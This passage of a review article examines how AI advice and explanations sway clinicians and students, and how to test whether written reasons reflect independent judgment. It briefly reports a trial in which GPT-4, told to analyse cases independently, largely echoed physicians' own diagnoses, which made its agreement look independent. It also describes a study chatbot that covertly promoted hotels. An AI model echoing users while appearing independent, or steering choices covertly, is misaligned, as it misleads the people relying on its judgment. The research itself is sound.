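| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Wrong advice was very harmful even without an explanation, but students who had started with the right answer lost another 14 points when the advice came with one. If asked to justify their final answers, these students could have sincerely cited the AI's explanation, and a reader would not have known that they had first answered correctly.

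Khanna and colleagues account for the results with a model in which an explanation multiplies the odds a student gives to the recommended answer. Suppose she thinks an answer is 30% likely and the AI recommends it. If she knows that the AI is right 73% of the time and that its errors are spread evenly over the other four answers, her odds should become:

(0.30 × 0.73) / (0.70 × 0.27 / 4) ≈ 4.6

That is a probability of 82%, and an explanation that doubles the odds raises it to 90%. She would be right to raise it if the AI's explanations were more convincing when its answers were right. The model assumes that they are equally convincing on average whether the answer is right or wrong, so explanations make students more certain without helping them tell good advice from bad. This assumption is plausible for a language model that can write fluently in support of any diagnosis. But the model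 does not include students who check the medical facts in an explanation, and some presumably did.

Some students saw the advice as probabilities, such as 70% for one answer and 30% for another, which might have encouraged them to doubt it. When the advice was wrong, adding an explanation lowered these students' accuracy by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 points for students who saw a single answer. The students who saw probabilities were still more accurate (11.6% against 7.3%), so the probabilities may have helped somewhat even with an explanation.

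Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, report a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations reduced the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it.

### Sound facts in support of a wrong answer

An explanation can mislead even when every statement in it is true. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students analysed chest X-rays with an AI system that offered different types of explanation or none. When the system's answer was wrong, correct explanations misled people into agreeing with it. A reviewer who checked only whether the medical statements in a note were true could therefore approve a note that supported the wrong conclusion.

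Prescribers face a similar problem when an AI system lists facts about the patient. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. Five specialists had scored the possible drugs for each patient from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The clinicians' choices averaged 0.357 without a recommendation, 0.299 with a wrong one and 0.384 with a correct one, though the gain with correct recommendations could be due to chance.

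Some recommendations came with four aspects of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction. When a recommendation with this explanation was wrong, clinicians averaged 0.262, significantly lower than with no recommendation, but their average confidence was 3.67 out of 5 in both cases. A clinician who copied the four points into her note would have given a specific, confident and factually correct reason for a poor choice. However, much of the harm may have come from the recommendation itself, since clinicians averaged 0.298 when wrong recommendations had no explanation, which was not significantly different from 0.262.

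Clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning rated the recommendations as more useful, but those most familiar with it chose a drug in line with the recommendation only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. As with the intensive-care doctors at Imperial College, clinicians' ratings of usefulness were a poor guide to how much the recommendations influenced them.

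Clinicians can also fail to act on an explanation that reveals a fault in the system. Michigan Engineering describes a study in which biased models reduced clinicians' accuracy. The explanations showed that the models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but this did not help the clinicians regain their accuracy.

### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

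In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues are more optimistic about explanations. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The table shows the share of GPT-4's diagnoses that were right, the radiologists' improvement over colleagues without AI, and how often they gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 when it was wrong.

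| Output | GPT-4 right | Improvement in accuracy | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short justifications | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the step-by-step explanation produced a statistically significant improvement. Spitzer and colleagues believe it helped radiologists judge whether GPT-4 was right, though the evidence for this is mixed. It clearly did better than the list, but radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with it as with little or no explanation. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it explained its steps. In the cases where GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step explanations made no significant difference. However, that comparison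 leaves out the cases where the format may have mattered most, and an analysis of all the cases that adjusted for GPT-4's errors still favoured step-by-step explanations.

When GPT-4's diagnosis was correct, the quality of its explanation hardly affected whether radiologists agreed. With step-by-step output, they agreed in 90.8% of cases when the explanation was correct and 94.0% when it contained errors. Many had perhaps recognised the disease themselves and paid little attention to the explanation. If one of them had pasted the faulty explanation into her report, she would have recorded a bad reason in place of her own good one. The recorded reason might not have been GPT-4's either, since, as Spitzer and colleagues note, a language model's explanation can misrepresent how it reached its answer.

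### Physicians who resisted wrong advice

Wrong AI advice misled experienced physicians much less than laypeople in a study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with an AI system that explained its reasoning in plain language. Laypeople's accuracy improved by about 13% when the system was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing rationale.

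However, according to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, laypeople decided whether a mole was cancerous, while physicians had the harder task of giving a differential diagnosis, a list of diseases that could explain what they saw. A physician may be able to add the system's wrong suggestion to this list without dropping her own correct one, so her accuracy could stay steady even if the advice influenced her.

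The medical students are a better comparison, because they did the same task as the physicians and deferred more to wrong advice. This fits the other experiments, in which explanations harmed students. But expertise can't fully account for the difference, since the antidepressant prescribers had a median of ten years' experience and still did worse with wrong recommendations. Their task may have given them less to check the advice against. They scored only 0.357 without advice, and choosing among several reasonable antidepressants is probably less clear-cut than recognising a rash.

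Orson Xu, who led the skin study, thinks physicians resisted because they compared the AI's answer with a diagnosis they already had in mind, whereas laypeople used the explanation to form an opinion. In support of this, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that when the AI was wrong, both groups did worse if they had seen its suggestion before making their own judgment. The antidepressant prescribers saw the recommendation together with the patient's description, so they had no chance to decide first.

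Even so, many of the Chinese students abandoned correct answers that they had recorded before seeing any advice. An earlier opinion probably protects people mainly when they know enough to defend it. This explanation would fit all these results, but it was devised after they were known, and the studies also differ in their AI systems, cases and measures of accuracy.

The physicians did best when they saw only the AI's prediction, with no explanation, which suggests that the people best able to check an explanation may also need it least. A detailed reason from an experienced physician who had already made her own diagnosis deserves more credit than the same words from a student who read the explanation first. However, notes rarely show whether the writer made a diagnosis before reading the explanation.

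### Comparing the reason with the machine's text

An obvious way to detect borrowing is to compare a written reason with the AI's explanation. A simple measure is the Jaccard coefficient:

**Word overlap = number of different words in both texts / number of different words in either text**

Suppose an AI system writes "Swollen ankles and breathlessness suggest heart failure," and a doctor writes "Heart failure: breathlessness and swollen ankles." The texts share six of their seven different words, so the overlap is 6/7, or 0.86. Yet she may have examined the patient and written her note before the system produced anything. Her colleague drops his own diagnosis of asthma because of the explanation, then writes "Typical cardiac presentation." His note shares no words with the explanation, so the overlap is 0.

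In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) used this measure and three others to study how AI suggestions affect writing. Forty-seven people read a short story by O. Henry and completed two writing tasks about it, one with an AI suggestion and one without. Welzel and Vincent compared every answer with the AI's suggestion for that task, even when the writer had not seen it. The answers written without a suggestion gave them a baseline for how similar two texts will be just because they are about the same story.

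The average word overlap with the suggestion was 0.108 for people who saw it and 0.093 for people who did not. Grammatical structure and positive or negative tone were also closer to the suggestion among people who saw it. Similarity of meaning, the most relevant measure for a written reason, was 0.676 for people who saw the suggestion and 0.642 for people who did not, but this difference could be due to chance. Such high similarity without seeing the suggestion would be a problem in medicine too, because doctors who describe the same patient will mention many of the same findings.

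These averages are of little use for judging an individual. If the scores follow a bell curve, using the midpoint between 0.093 and 0.108 as a cutoff would correctly identify whether a writer had seen the suggestion about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It would be right about two-thirds of the time in the task where people saw a complete answer, but little better than chance in the task where they saw only bullet points.

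Most people who used a suggestion apparently took more than wording from it. Of the 37 who reported using one, 22 said it had given them direction and only 10 mentioned wording or paraphrasing. Welzel and Vincent accept that a writer can adopt an AI's ideas and arguments in any format. They also didn't test whether the suggestions made people's writing better or worse, so high similarity isn't evidence of overreliance.

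### Reasons that don't mention the machine

People may also explain a decision without mentioning the AI. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had 274 Americans talk to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, asked for money without giving a cause, or recommended hotels while promoting some of them. No real money changed hands. Participants then gave reasons for their decisions, which two researchers sorted into practical, personal and AI-related reasons.

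Across the three situations, people mentioned practical or personal reasons more often than they mentioned the AI. One person who chose a promoted hotel wrote that it had the right amenities and was within budget. Another, who chose a different hotel, wrote "Great location and fits the budget." A reader could not tell from these reasons which person had followed the chatbot, let alone whether it had influenced either of them.

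Some people may have left the chatbot out of their reasons because it made no difference to their choice, while others may have been hiding its influence or unaware of it. Everyone in the experiment talked to a chatbot, so there was no group to show how many people would have donated or picked the same hotel without one. Someone who donated because "I care about children not suffering" probably cared about this beforehand, even if they would not have donated without the chatbot.

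Whether people mention the AI also seems to depend on what they have recently been thinking about. Before the conversation, about half the participants played a language model in a short tutorial on how such models are trained, and the rest watched a video on the history of AI. The tutorial group cited the AI more often when they agreed to donate or chose a promoted hotel, though Fan and colleagues report this only as a descriptive difference. That group was also less likely to be persuaded overall, so more mentions of the AI didn't mean it had more influence.

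A doctor's note can mislead in the same way. The doctor may describe the X-ray in her own words and not mention the AI, even though she interpreted the white patch as pneumonia only because the AI had suggested it. People similarly reinterpret evidence to fit a verdict they already favour.

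## How to test whether a written reason reflects the reasoning behind a decision

A written reason is evidence of deliberation only if people who deliberated are more likely to write it than people who didn't. An invented example shows how little a common reason may be worth. Two hundred doctors override the same alert, and half of them thought about the patient first. Of the 100 who deliberated, 90 click "Will monitor", but so do 80 of the 100 who didn't. A reader who sees "Will monitor" should therefore raise the chance that the doctor deliberated from 50% to only about 53%:

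90 / (90 + 80) ≈ 0.53

Now suppose the reason survives a check that 80% of the doctors who deliberated would pass, compared with 20% of the others. The same even chance rises to 80%:

80 / (80 + 20) = 0.80

These percentages are made up, and the real ones are probably unknown in any hospital. The result also depends on how many doctors deliberate. If only one in five does, passing the check raises the chance that a doctor deliberated to just 50%. A check also loses value once people learn to pass it. If 60% of the doctors who didn't deliberate could pass, a pass would raise a 50% chance of deliberation to only 57%. Readers need checks that people who didn't think about the case would usually fail.

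### Recording a judgment before the advice appears

If a doctor enters her own dose or diagnosis before she sees the machine's, a reader can use that entry to check a later note such as "in line with my own assessment".

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI's recommendation when it differs from her own. Two doctors could write identical notes and each end up agreeing with an AI system about 95 of 100 patients, yet differ in reliance. If one reached the AI's answer on her own for 80 patients and switched to it for 15 of the other 20, her reliance is 75%. If the other agreed from the start about all 95 and never switched, her reliance is zero.

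When the first judgment matches the advice, a reader learns that the doctor could reach the answer alone, but not why she reached it.

Asking for a first judgment can also change how people respond to advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) argues that people who see a question and the advice together have less incentive to engage with the problem, which can make over-reliance look artificially high. If so, doctors who must answer first may think harder than they would on a ward where the advice appears right away.

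*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) varied whether physicians or GPT-4 went first. Seventy American physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to collaborate on diagnosis. Twenty-seven saw its analysis before giving their own. The other 43 wrote their answers first, pasted them into the system along with the case, read its analysis, and then revised or kept them. The answers included findings for and against each possible diagnosis, a final diagnosis and next steps.

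Physicians scored 85% overall when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they assessed the case first, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. But scores for written findings differed by only 0.4 points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 2.6), so someone grading the findings could not have told which physicians had started from the AI's analysis. Both groups had seen that analysis by the end and could use it, which makes the similar scores less surprising.

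Physicians in the second group answered before reading the AI's analysis, so the researchers could see what changed afterward. Their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The physicians who saw the AI's analysis first gave no earlier answers to compare, so nobody can say how much it influenced any of them.

For this test to work, the first judgment has to come before the machine's advice and also stay hidden from the machine. In the trial, the researchers had told the system to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers. But in a sample of 29 cases from each group, the system's list included all three of a physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. A physician could therefore sincerely write "AI independently agreed" about a system that had partly copied her.

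### Planting wrong advice

Wrong advice can distinguish a doctor who checks advice from one who follows it blindly, since both make the same decision when the advice is right. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a simulation, the same one that produced the eye-tracking results, in which each of 38 doctors saw six AI recommendations, two of them unsafe. One unsafe recommendation was a dramatic increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaky heart valves and raised blood pressure. Doctors prescribed a dose before and after seeing the AI dose, and said whether they would stop the AI dose if it were about to reach the patient automatically.

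The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92% for unsafe advice also includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion, but the 29% does not. The test needs safe recommendations because a doctor who stopped everything would catch every unsafe dose without assessing any patients. The 54-point gap suggests that the doctors' own assessments often affected their decisions.

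The test probably overstates how well doctors would do in practice. The researchers made the unsafe doses extreme and acknowledge that this may have inflated how often doctors stopped them. The doctors were also under no time pressure. Hospitals can't plant dangerous advice on a real ward, so the test will usually be artificial.

The unsafe advice also influenced the doctors' own doses. The doctors moved about the same share of the distance towards unsafe doses as towards safe ones, with no significant difference. A doctor could truthfully write "AI dose unsafe, rejected" after moving her own dose part of the way towards it. Two junior doctors who had meant to stop the unsafe dose gave in when a nurse, played by a researcher, argued for it.

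The simulation collected doses and ratings but no written reasons. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) combined planted errors with written reasons, though its participants were students. Each of 129 students on a data science course wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1 for improving it. Four suggestions were sound, and the researchers had planted a flaw in each of the other four, such as an invented theory with fictitious references. About half the students had to type a reason for accepting or rejecting each suggestion, while the rest accepted or rejected them without giving reasons.

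Requiring reasons cut acceptance of the flawed suggestions from 65% to 41%. Acceptance of the sound ones rose from 81% to 86%, a difference that could be due to chance. This is good evidence that written reasons can improve decisions, although the extra time, or the hint that some suggestions deserved doubt, may have helped.

The reasons were weaker. Students who accepted flawed suggestions mostly gave vague endorsements such as "worth adding", and some repeated the AI's claims about the benefits. Of those who rejected the invented theory, only 14 mentioned a factual problem, while 18 objected just that it contradicted or was irrelevant to their argument.

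Those 18 reasons may still have been the real ones. One student asked why they would propose evidence against their own side, and that could be why they rejected the theory. It is a poor reason, since a good proposal deals with opposing evidence, and the student would presumably have rejected a genuine theory for the same reason. Planting an error tests whether people resist it, but they can resist it for a bad reason and report that reason accurately.

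### Changing the cue that the reason names

If a doctor writes that she gave less fluid because of the patient's leaky heart valves, a researcher can show her the same patient with healthy valves and the same AI recommendation. If she now gives more fluid, the valves can affect her decision in the way she claimed. This comes closest to testing independent reasoning because the evidence changes while the advice stays the same.

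The case for using this test on written reasons about machine advice is an inference, since neither the intensive-care researchers nor Tao and colleagues tried it. Self-insight studies vary cues over many cases, but they estimate a person's general habits and can't explain a single decision. The students' proposals would suit the test well, because researchers could replace the invented theory with a genuine one that also opposed the student's argument. Students who rejected the invented theory only because it opposed their argument should also reject the genuine one, but those who spotted the fabrication should be more willing to accept the genuine one.

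A true reason can fail this test when the person has a second reason that would have led to the same decision. Suppose a doctor refuses to prescribe a drug because the patient has kidney failure, but would also have refused because the patient is allergic to it. If the researcher changes the case so that the kidneys are healthy, she still refuses, even though kidney failure was her reason. The researcher has to remove the allergy too.

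A false reason can also pass the test, because a doctor who never thought about the valves may notice them once she sees two patients who differ in nothing else. Researchers can reduce this risk by separating the two versions and mixing in other patients. They should also show the original patient again, unchanged, to measure how much her doses vary anyway. Doctors in the intensive-care simulation chose widely different doses from identical information, and one doctor's doses may vary from day to day. If she gives 50 ml/h more when nothing has changed, a rise of 50 ml/h with healthy valves is very weak evidence that the valves affected her decision.

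### Comparing the reason with logs or gaze

Logs are most useful for catching claims that are unlikely to be true. A doctor who cites a potassium result she never opened did not get it from the chart, though a nurse may have told her. Very short times are informative too. Ten of the students who had to give reasons accepted all eight suggestions, flaws included. Their median time was 123 seconds, or about 15 seconds to judge each suggestion and type a reason. The other students in that group took a median of 297 seconds.

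It is harder to draw conclusions when someone doesn't look at the evidence. The intensive-care doctors paid no more attention to the monitor or the chart after unsafe advice than after safe advice, yet they would have stopped most of the unsafe doses. They had already examined the patient, so they may not have needed to look again. A log that began when the advice appeared would omit that examination and make them seem careless.

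Gaze recordings also often fail. The eye-tracking glasses produced usable data for only 19 of the 38 doctors, and senior doctors made up 32% of those 19 but 55% of the whole sample. Even a good recording shows only where a doctor looked, and the eye-tracking results gave little evidence that this reveals how much the advice influenced the doctor.

### Checking facts and promises against the record

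The patient's record is the easiest evidence to get. It can show that promised care was not given. For example, Slight and colleagues found the promised monitoring in only about a third of the charts they checked. The record is less reliable for checking claims about examinations, because the doctor who makes the claim often also writes the record.

Such an entry seems more trustworthy when it is relevant to the patient's problem. When patients had abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, Berdahl and colleagues could not confirm 3 of 55 documented examinations of those areas (5%). For the same patients, they could not confirm 27 of 33 documented examinations of the ears, nose and throat (82%). Software that fills in standard text may explain much of this. A reason that cites an examination of the area the patient complained about therefore deserves more trust than the overall figures suggest.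 However, the numbers are small, and three of the 12 physicians withdrew their data after learning what the study was about.

Records also omit a lot of what doctors do. The systematic review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* describes a comparison of medical records with audio recordings of consultations. The records included only 31% of the advice to stop smoking and 29% of the counselling about alcohol, but 83% of the blood-pressure measurements. If a doctor writes that she warned a patient about bleeding and the chart doesn't mention it, she may well have given the warning.

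### Testing one acceptance and one override

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) describes a clinician choosing between doing nothing and giving diuretics, drugs that make the body shed fluid. An AI tool displayed the predicted risk under each option. The clinician chose diuretics, explaining that the AI seemed to be suggesting them based on data from 100 patients.

If the clinician had recorded a preference before seeing the prediction, a reader could tell whether the tool determined the choice or only confirmed it. Researchers could also reverse the two risks for a patient who plainly needed diuretics. A clinician who then did nothing would be following the tool against the evidence. Researchers could also change the 100 patients mentioned in the explanation to five. If the clinician still followed the prediction, the amount of data was probably not the reason.

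A log could show whether the clinician opened the predicted risks, and the chart could confirm the order for diuretics, but neither would show much about how the patient's condition affected the decision. To test that, researchers would have to keep the prediction the same and change the case so that the patient was dehydrated. If the clinician still chose diuretics, the reasoning could lack any independence even if the stated reason was true.

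Suppose the doctor in the warfarin case overrides the alert and types "Took both in March, clotting stable, retest Thursday." She placed the order before the alert appeared, so the alert didn't give her the idea of prescribing the antibiotic. But the order doesn't show that she had already thought about bleeding. She could have looked for a justification after seeing the alert. A log would help by showing whether she opened the March results before or after it appeared.

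If researchers planted false alerts, they would have to mix them with alerts she should follow. They could also show her the same patient, but with a March test showing dangerously slow clotting. If she still overrode the alert, the original stable result probably wasn't what had reassured her. Researchers can use the record to confirm all three parts of her comment, though they have to wait until Thursday for the last.

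An override that looks careless can reflect a judgment. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted medication hazards, nearly half the groups missed a recorded opioid allergy. Some participants knew about the allergy and gave the drug anyway, citing prior tolerance or doubting the record. An observer who saw only that they gave the drug could not have told them apart from participants who had missed the allergy.

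### Conditions that make a reason more or less informative

The conditions under which a reason is written affect how much it is worth as evidence. Heavy workloads, for example, leave less time for the thinking that the reason is supposed to describe. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, over half of the physicians surveyed admitted that they occasionally deleted alerts without reading them thoroughly. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* cites evidence that physicians accept fewer alerts as the number of alerts grows. These findings are about attention and acceptance, so the effect of workload on whether written reasons are true is an inference.

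In the table, "direct" means researchers compared written reasons or clinical notes with other evidence. "Inferred" means the support comes from related behaviour, such as spoken reports or decisions made without written reasons.

| Condition | More informative | Less informative | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Written within seconds of the decision | Written hours or days later | Inferred from spoken reports and from swapped choices, which people missed more often after a delay |
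| Specificity | Names a finding in this patient that the machine did not supply | Stock phrase, or a detail from the machine's explanation | Direct but mixed: specific complaints exposed faulty alerts, but people also gave specific reasons for choices they never made |
| Checkability | States a fact, reading or dated action | States only "clinical judgment" | Direct: chart reviews and observers identified unsupported claims |
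| Prior commitment | Own judgment recorded before the advice and hidden from the machine | No earlier judgment, or an order the writer now has to defend | Inferred: Everett and colleagues varied the order but did not test whether reasons were true |
| Audience | Informed reader whose preferred answer is unknown | Reader whose preferred answer is obvious, or who may assign blame | Inferred from experiments on accountability |
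| Workload | Few alerts and time to examine the case | Many alerts and constant interruptions | Inferred from habitual dismissal and unread alerts |
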